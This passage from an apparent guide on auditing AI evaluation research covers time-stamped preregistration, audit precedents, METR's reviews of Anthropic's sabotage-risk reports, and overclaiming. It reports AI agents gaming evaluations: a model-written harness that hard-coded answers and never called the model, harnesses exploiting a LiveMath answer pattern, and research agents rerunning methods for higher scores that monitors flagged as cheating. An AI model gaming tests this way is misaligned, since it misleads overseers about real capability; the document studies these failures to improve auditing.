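A time stamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date. To show that the plan came before the results, an auditor also needs the earliest date anyone could have produced the results, which none of these methods provides. The auditor cannot use them to detect a secret pilot or a set of spare plans, because every file the auditor receives will have the right date.

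Some outside facts set the earliest date a test could have been run. Nobody without early access can test a model before its release, and the protocol that Thomas and colleagues proposed relies on this. Panossian's random assignment also did not exist when the plan was sealed, although someone could have compared the formats earlier under a different assignment. Panossian discloses that an earlier version of the apparatus failed before anyone saw its outcomes. An auditor could not have learned of that version from the time stamps alone.

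An auditor can compare KM's log with records held by other companies. If the log accounts for 2,000 calls to the judge and the provider's invoice shows 9,000, KM needs to explain the other 7,000. A matching invoice is weaker evidence, because KM could have used a second account or run a model on its own computer without generating an invoice.

### A plan kept in the project's own files

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a controller meant to keep a language model calm when a user provokes it. A small model rates the intensity and tone of each message. Fixed code then uses the ratings to choose an instruction for the main model, such as to respond to the evidence and ignore the emotional charge. Sharma tested the controller on four models and had each one judge all the answers, giving 16 combinations of model and judge. The plan required answers to be rated calmer with the controller in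 all 16. They were rated calmer in 15, and the difference was significant in 13. Sharma reports that the study missed its registered criterion.

According to the paper, Sharma locked the main plan on 10 June 2026, before generating any answers for that stage, and saw the results the next day. The paper names no outside registry or time-stamping service for the plans. Sharma released them with the paper in July, in a public repository and an archive. The archive's date can confirm that the plans existed in July, weeks after the results, but an auditor can't use it to verify the earlier dates Sharma reports.

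Those dates affect how much the results prove. Sharma locked a second plan, which added the fourth model, on 20 June. By then, nine of the 16 results were known, including the one that failed. If the dates are right, the second plan could be a prior commitment for only the seven new combinations. The controller came out significantly calmer in six of those seven.

Sharma's records are much better for the fourth step of an audit. Anyone can download the models' answers, nearly 10,000 scores from the judges, and the scripts that turn the scores into the published figures. They can also rescore the saved answers with other judges, even after the original models become unavailable.

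The fifth step is only partly possible, because Sharma withheld the test messages, the prompts, the judges' scoring instructions and the controller's exact settings. The stated reason for withholding the test messages is that future models might be trained on them. An auditor can read the models' replies but not the exact messages they answered. Sharma also removed a block of analysis from the public copies of the longer conversations because it revealed the controller's settings. The removal is documented, but the shortened files no longer match the hashes made when the conversations were generated, so an outsider cannot use those hashes to confirm that nothing else changed.

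One of Sharma's practice runs shows why an auditor needs to check the inputs. The software failed to pass the rating of the message's tone to the controller. The controller multiplies intensity by hostility to compute provocation, so without the tone rating it always got zero and never started its calming response. The run still met its targets, apparently because other parts of the setup, such as a calm default instruction and a lower temperature, had made the answers calmer. Sharma found and fixed the fault before the main test. An auditor who recomputed only the judges' scores would have confirmed the result without learning that the controller's response to hostility played no part in it. The log of the controller's inputs would have shown that the tone rating was missing.

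Stamping a hash of the plan on 10 June would have taken a few minutes and kept its contents private.

### What auditors found in medical trials

The most thorough public audit of this kind comes from medicine. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with the outcomes its researchers had specified before the trial began. Only 29 trials had a public protocol that predated the trial, so the team used registry entries for the others. Researchers who openly declared a change to their outcomes passed the check.

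Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 87% includes trials with any discrepancy, however small, so it does not mean that 87% of the trials reached a wrong conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge the researchers' motives or whether patients might come to harm. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) left out a registered primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of earlier audits, in which changes of outcome favored significant results in half of the trials where this could be checked.

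The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes. Editors can therefore keep an auditor's findings from the original paper's readers.

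Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours. One researcher extracted the outcomes, a second checked them, and a senior colleague repeated the extraction. The team published all its working sheets so that the trials' researchers and the editors could check and challenge every judgment. The feedback revealed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, though there may be others that nobody reported.

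### Deviations in registered psychology papers

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every paper that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 papers had 38 registered plans, 11 of which could not be assessed. For four of these, it was unclear which document was the final plan or where to find it. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of them did not include a statistical analysis.

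Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans in every respect the team checked, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

Many of the deviations may have been harmless. One study recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake and disclosed it, but a mistake that small would also have counted if undisclosed. Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation whenever there was reasonable doubt, which would lower the count. They also sent their assessments to the papers' authors and made some corrections after the replies. The sample is small and comes from one journal in the first years of its badge, so the 89% may not hold for later work.

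The auditors' practical difficulties would arise with language model studies too. Researchers changed their terms between the plan and the paper, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias", and the auditors had to decide whether these were the same measure. Some plans were so vague that almost any analysis would have fit them. The journal had awarded the badges without reviewing the plans.

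### A preregistration that did not cover the main claim

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 16 newly discovered effects in social science. Four laboratories had found the effects and repeated one another's studies, using large samples, preregistration and openly shared materials. The Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework, announced the paper in *The reforms are working*. It reported that effects in the independent repetitions were on average 97% as large as in the original tests, and presented the paper as evidence that these practices could make findings more replicable. The center's executive director co-wrote the paper.

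The paper stated that all its analyses were preregistered, including those for the project as a whole, and gave a link. In the blog post *Of course it's preregistered, just give me a sec*, Jessica (2023), a computer scientist, reports that the link led to two analysis plans, from 2018 and 2019. One described an analysis that appeared only in the appendix, and the other described exploratory analyses that were not in the paper. Neither covered the main analysis of how often the effects replicated, and the team added the files containing that analysis about a year after the second plan.

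Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, report that the project's registered hypothesis concerned a "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon can weaken it. The results did not support this hypothesis, and the researchers moved most of them to the supplement. The published article was about replicability instead.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists misstated hypotheses, incorrect claims that measures and analyses were preregistered, choices made with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. She had been a reviewer in the investigation and supported the retraction, so her account is not neutral. The authors published a response, and one of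 their critics disputes its version of events.

The retraction shows that the registered plans did not include the analysis behind the paper's main claim, not that the 16 effects are false. The plans were public and dated, so checking the time stamps would not have revealed the problem. An auditor had to open the files and compare them with the paper, which is the second step in the sequence. Before publication, the journal's reviewers had raised related concerns about missing details of the pilot studies, but the paper was still published with its claim about preregistration.

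We can't estimate from one case how often this happens. Jessica agrees with a commenter that the paper received far more scrutiny than the average one, partly because it was about research reform.

### Outside reviews of AI developers' reports

AI developers have begun to let outsiders review some of their safety reports. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models might act covertly against the people using or overseeing them. Two reviews accompanied it, one from a separate team inside the company and one from METR.

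METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had removed some passages from the public report, and METR (2025) found the removals justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic's team largely accepted the two reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. The team thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

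METR got similar access for a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of that report, METR (2026) says it received the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important. It also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public cannot see.

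The text changed while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's section on the risks of automated research, it again produced an original and an updated review. When METR (2026) published the updated review, it still expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the review anticipated. Readers therefore have to check which version METR read to know what it approved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from its previous review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the earlier report.

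These reviews are valuable because METR could question the developer and read material that no other outsider had seen. But the reviewers mainly assess whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. To audit the evaluations behind that conclusion, they would need more records, starting with a dated plan for each test and a log of every run. Otherwise, a reviewer may find the evidence convincing without learning whether the developer ran a test five times and reported only one of the runs.

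METR has since gained more independence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more control over what it published than developers had given it in earlier evaluations. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring such records, though signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and signatories agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including methods and results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also agree to keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments. The EU's AI Office can ask to see these records.

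Descriptions of evaluations would help with the later steps of an audit if they are detailed enough. They would help less with the first step, because a developer can write a full description after seeing the results. To detect selective reporting, a regulator would need to ask for plans time-stamped by an outside party and a list of all runs, including abandoned ones.

Illinois passed a law in 2026 under which audits of AI developers begin in 2028. Whatever the auditors are asked to check, they will depend on the records that developers have kept by then. A developer can rerun a test or rewrite a summary for an auditor, but if it didn't timestamp its plan before the original test, it cannot do so afterwards.

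### Obstacles to an audit

Many of the most important models are confidential. A developer may let an auditor send questions to a model but not examine its weights, and the auditor then cannot tell whether it is the model that was originally tested. If the weights were hashed at the time of the test, an auditor visiting the company could compute the hash again on the company's own machines and compare the two, without taking a copy of the model.

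Providers also retire old model versions. After that, nobody can generate new answers from the model, so an auditor who finds an error in the prompt cannot learn what the correct prompt would have produced. The auditor can still rescore the saved answers and recompute the results. Providers may retire the judge model too, so researchers should save its replies in full and have people label a sample of the answers while the judge is still available.

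Some test materials are dangerous to publish. In an evaluation of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, the questions and correct answers could help an attacker. The developer can publish a hash of the full test and show the contents only to a vetted auditor. The public still cannot judge the questions, but it can be sure that a second auditor years later is reading the same ones. Redactions also need a record of the place, length and reason for each, so that an auditor can confirm that the developer removed nothing else.

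The hardest obstacle is the auditor's relationship with the developer. Goldacre and colleagues could choose their trials by publication date without anyone's permission because the papers and registries were public. An auditor of a private model needs the developer's invitation, and the developer can decline to invite a critic back. Payment from the developer adds to the pressure on the auditor. So does a developer's right to approve the text, which OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers must rely on the auditor's assurance that such a right did not change the conclusions.

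Publishing the terms of the audit arrangement would help readers judge it. They need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor asked for and did not get, and who could change the report. The auditor should also choose which evaluations to examine. Suppose a developer has run 40 evaluations and eight have serious undisclosed deviations. A developer that picks ten for the audit can leave out all eight, but if the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one is about 92%.

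## How does candid reporting differ from overclaiming?

A report can overclaim even when all its numbers are accurate. Such a report misleads readers through the writer's choice of which numbers to put first, what to compare them with, and how broadly to state the conclusion.

KM, the researcher in the invented example, fine-tuned Larch-8B to agree less often with users' false statements. Earlier sections assumed a clear success, but this one assumes a less clear result. Each model answers 290 prompts, 58 on each of five topics, and every answer is valid. The original model agrees with 87 false statements (30%) and the fine-tuned model with 70 (24%). The fall is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 13 (p = 0.11). Under KM's plan, this result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and a fall of 10 points.

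KM then looks at each topic separately, which was not in the plan. On health, agreement falls from 18 of 58 to 8 of 58, with a p-value of about 0.03. The usual correction for five tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, so this result is not significant. If the fine-tuning did nothing, at least one of five independent topics would give a p-value this low about 12% of the time. On the other four topics together, agreement falls only from 69 of 232 to 62 of 232.

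### Two summaries of one result

KM could write this:

> Fine-tuning teaches language models to disagree with misinformed users, cutting agreement with false health claims by 56% (p = 0.03). Sycophancy also fell across the whole test, from 87 cases to 70.

Or this:

> One fine-tuned copy of Larch-8B agreed with 24% of false statements, compared with 30% for the original. The 95% interval for this 6-point fall ran from a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise, so the registered test was inconclusive. In an unplanned comparison of five topics, agreement on health fell from 18 of 58 statements to 8 of 58. The p-value of 0.03 was above the corrected threshold of 0.01, and the result needs a new test.

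| Overclaimed | Candid | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "language models" | "one fine-tuned copy of Larch-8B" | KM tested one model from one training run |
| "teaches ... to stand up to misinformed users" | "agreement ... was 24%, compared with 30%" | KM counted agreement and did not study why it changed |
| Health comes first | The registered outcome comes first | KM chose the health result after seeing the data |
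| "by 56%" | "from 18 of 58 statements to 8 of 58" | The whole change is ten answers |
| "p = 0.03" | "against a corrected threshold of 0.01" | KM looked at five topics |
| "also fell across the whole test" | "the registered test was inconclusive" | The overall fall could be due to chance |

The first summary contains errors at several steps between the data and the conclusion. Published retests from 2025 and 2026 give real examples of some of them.

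### An exploratory result presented as confirmatory

KM's health result is a reasonable lead, and becomes an overclaim only when KM presents it as the main finding. Researchers who search automatically for better harnesses make the same mistake if they report the winning version's score from the search as the gain.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three search programs on four benchmarks, in 25 combinations of program, benchmark and model. In 21 of these, there was a statistically significant gain on the questions used in the search. They then tested the winning harnesses on new questions. Excluding one benchmark, whose problems are described below, the gain was smaller on the new questions in 13 of 15 combinations and less than half as large in eight. In four, the winning harness did worse than the original.

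Researchers often guard against this by choosing the winner on a separate validation set. When Ding and colleagues did so with one of the programs, the score on new questions improved in 10 of 16 combinations and fell in the other six.

### A weak baseline

An intervention looks better than it is if the original model's score is measured too low. In 2025, several papers reported large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. In one, *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards.

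Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven such papers with scores from official releases and standardized tests. They found that the papers significantly underreported what the models could do before training. *Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% before training, while a standardized test gave 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards would be only about 6 points.

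However, this comparison mixes two test setups, and the standardized one might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much the training achieved. They ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers, which would let others test both models the same way.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did use one setup for the original and trained models. Two of their tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, come from a mathematics competition and are very small. On the 30 problems from 2024, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, so a single run says little. They averaged ten runs with different random seeds:

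| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both sets of problems.

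A baseline can also be weak because it gets less computing power. To avoid this, Ding and colleagues gave the original harness as much computing power as the new one used, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on CREATE, a test of creative associations, the extra computing power alone recovered 49% of the gain from one search. With a Qwen model, the original harness then beat the new one. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the reasons that many reported training gains are not yet well supported.

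### A metric taken for the trait

In one of the searches, a very small model's score rose from 0% to 100% on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model has to find and move objects. Ding and colleagues read the new harness and found that it never called the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, had filled it with fixed rules, including a table of likely places for 47 objects.

New test games did not expose the problem because the rules also worked on them. This is the benchmark left out of the earlier count, and its gains carried over almost completely.

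New questions can also share a flaw with the old ones. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search included the option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times, and all three search programs found this pattern. With one of the resulting harnesses, the model correctly answered all 53 new questions that included the option, but only 22 of the 71 without it.

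To separate such shortcuts from real improvement, Ding and colleagues split each gain into three parts:

gain = O + T + G.

O, for overfitting, is the drop in score when the known shortcuts are disabled. T is the gain from giving the original harness equal compute. G is the remainder. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals.

On average, O was 54% of the gain and T was 14%. Averaging their published figures by benchmark gives a more varied picture:

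| Benchmark | Significant gains | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Saying that half of the gain from harness search is overfitting would therefore also be an overclaim, because the average depends heavily on which benchmarks Ding and colleagues chose. A large G doesn't prove that a harness is better, either. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses with a G of 100% did worse than the original on new tasks. Ding and colleagues call G an upper bound on real improvement because they can remove only the shortcuts they detect.

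Training can also raise accuracy without adding knowledge. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes how a model may learn to answer confidently where it used to abstain, which raises its accuracy because some of its guesses will be right. Arcadia Impact ran three case studies of AI agents doing alignment research and found that agents told to raise a score often misunderstood the spirit of the task.

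### One model taken for all

The abstract of *Spurious Rewards* states that random and other uninformative rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two models from other developers. Anyone who cites the paper to show that rewards hardly matter is therefore claiming more than the paper does. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task.

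Relying on a single training run is a similar mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates how many runs a researcher needs in each condition to defend a gain: 16 for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures match a standard formula,

n = 2 × 2.80² × s² / d²,

where d is the gain and s is the standard deviation between runs, if s is 5 points and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

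The mathematics retests varied the random seeds used to generate the models' answers but did not repeat the training. The results therefore support the claim that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but they provide much less evidence that repeating the training would improve the model again.

### A correlation taken for a mechanism

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

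Another model rated the complexity of each of the agents' methods from 1 to 100, and the more complex methods tended to perform better. This doesn't show that complexity helps, because the methods became both more complex and more successful as the runs went on. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation weakened or reversed. They report both results, which could save other researchers from building complicated methods for no benefit.

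### No detected harm taken for safety

Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other things, so Chen and colleagues also tested knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's.

Checking whether the confidence intervals of the original and modified models overlap catches large losses in accuracy but can miss smaller ones. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model answers 70% of them correctly. Each 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way, so the two intervals separate only if the measured score falls by about 8 points. A method that lowered the model's true accuracy by 5 points would pass at least 85% of the time.

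The abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability". What appears to be a later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), uses "largely preserving", which fits the capability check better. Anthropic, where some of the work took place, wrote in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but acknowledged further down that they may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

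Overclaiming is riskier when the research is about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a model safe.

### A title and its limits

The title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* contains two broad terms, "reliably" and "alignment failures". Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

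share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve results on all of them.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people measure success. For four of the ten failures, the best methods closed less than half the gap. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten. The methods chosen for further tests also helped in larger models and in nearly all the simulated conversations that probed for the same misbehavior.

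The body of the paper supports "reliably" in the sense that the search found an improvement every time, but not in the sense that the trained models behave reliably, since most of the sycophancy gap remained.

"Alignment failures" in the original title is too broad without a qualifier. Chen and colleagues state in the limitations that their results may not extend to failures that are hard to measure, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. What appears to be the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which corrects both problems. The abstract has the narrower scope in both versions, so the original title was too broad for the paper but did not contradict it.

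Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, whom they asked to spend up to eight hours developing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as direct.

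Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, as with the twenty checkpoints in the earlier example. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had independent random errors of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 8 points too high.

The original abstract reports that the human methods "underperform" but doesn't mention that the humans had only one attempt. The other version calls them "one-shot methods", a small addition that gives anyone who reads only the abstract one of the two main reasons for caution.

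Anthropic's summary keeps the caveat that the comparison is not direct. However, its chart compares Claude's best methods, which closed 85% of the deception gap averaged over several runs, with people's ideas, which closed 20% on average. This compares the best of many attempts with an average of all attempts. According to the same summary, Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

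A second claim in the summary is harder to defend. Anthropic describes a solution developed by Claude Sonnet 5 as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The solution used just over 2,000 training examples to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It was Sonnet 5's best result, but it closed only 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had also used that audit to choose the solution. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding covers only the ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment overall.

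### How other people overstate careful results

METR expected readers to overgeneralize its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI. It later explained that one option for the wording of its main chart was "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which would have left out the slowdown. The evidence for overestimation was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and METR thought that finding would apply in more settings.

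METR's researchers also believed that AI was improving quickly, but they knew they could be wrong. If they were, playing down the slowdown would have pushed readers toward the same mistake. If METR had published the numbers without a takeaway, hurried readers would have made up their own. METR decided to say that AI slowed the developers down, and used the title and subtitle to describe the developers' experience, the size of their projects, and the number of people and tasks.

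An earlier misunderstanding influenced this choice. Many readers thought METR's work on the length of tasks that AI can complete covered all tasks, although METR meant software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

METR's follow-up trial was easier to misquote. Despite METR's warning that the data were unreliable, people online turned its estimate for the returning programmers, 18% less time with AI, into an "18% productivity boost", which Bowley corrected. (If the estimate were right, taking 18% less time would mean finishing about 22% more tasks per hour.)

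Bowley's correction goes slightly too far the other way by describing developers in general as unwilling to work without AI. METR thought the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks.

Researchers also misdescribe each other's findings. A later paper by Tomar describes Xu and Chen's work as showing that harness search mostly repairs a limit on the model's reasoning. That explanation fits several of their results, but Xu and Chen object that their findings for Qwen3-14B do not support applying it to every gain.

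### Understating results

Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that understating results also misleads. In his view, researchers reacting against hype had made false claims about what language technology could not do, which hurt their credibility and left people less prepared for the technology's effects.

KM would make this mistake by writing that the fine-tuning had no effect. The interval includes a fall of 13 points, more than the 10-point fall KM had hoped for, so the study cannot rule out a useful improvement.

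Hochlehnert and colleagues come close to the same error in the caption to their main results, which states that reinforcement learning does not yield "meaningful performance gains". Anyone who read only the caption would think the method had failed everywhere. Their text more accurately reports DeepScaleR's gain and significant gains for several models that had not yet learned to reason from another model's examples. One of these models rose from 64% to 79% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

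A long list of caveats can make a paper look cautious without changing its main claim. Suppose a researcher writes "fine-tuning reduces sycophancy" in the abstract and lists twelve limitations in an appendix, one of which is that the main result was not statistically significant. The problem is in the paper, but readers of the abstract will draw the wrong conclusion, and readers of the appendix have to find the one important caveat among eleven minor ones. Any limitation that could make the main claim false should be stated in the same sentence as the claim.

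### Why registration does not prevent overclaiming

KM could follow the registered plan exactly and still publish the overclaimed summary. The plan specifies the test and what counts as an inconclusive result, but not which finding comes first in the abstract or how KM may describe an unplanned analysis. A reader who chose to compare the plan with the paper could spot the problem.

A pre-registered plan can also contain a weakness that leads to overclaiming. Xu and Chen's second plan, for example, left out the comparison with a fixed answer. If a measure doesn't capture the trait, registering it guarantees only that the researcher will report it as planned.

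Chen and colleagues required something like registration from their agents. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the software then froze. This stopped agents from inventing a rationale after seeing the score. It did not remove the advantage of picking the best of 150 frozen papers, or stop agents from rerunning an unchanged method to try for a higher score. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved such reruns. The frozen papers also did not constrain the title that the human researchers chose for the whole project.

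Researchers can extend the plan to cover the wording, as Panossian did by registering the exact sentence to use if the hypothesis failed. KM could have added two lines:

> If the main test is inconclusive, the abstract will begin with the overall difference and its interval and describe the result as inconclusive. Any analysis by topic will be labeled "exploratory" wherever it appears.

These lines would have ruled out the first summary. They would not bind people who later cite the paper, but anyone who copied KM's opening sentence would at least repeat the registered result.
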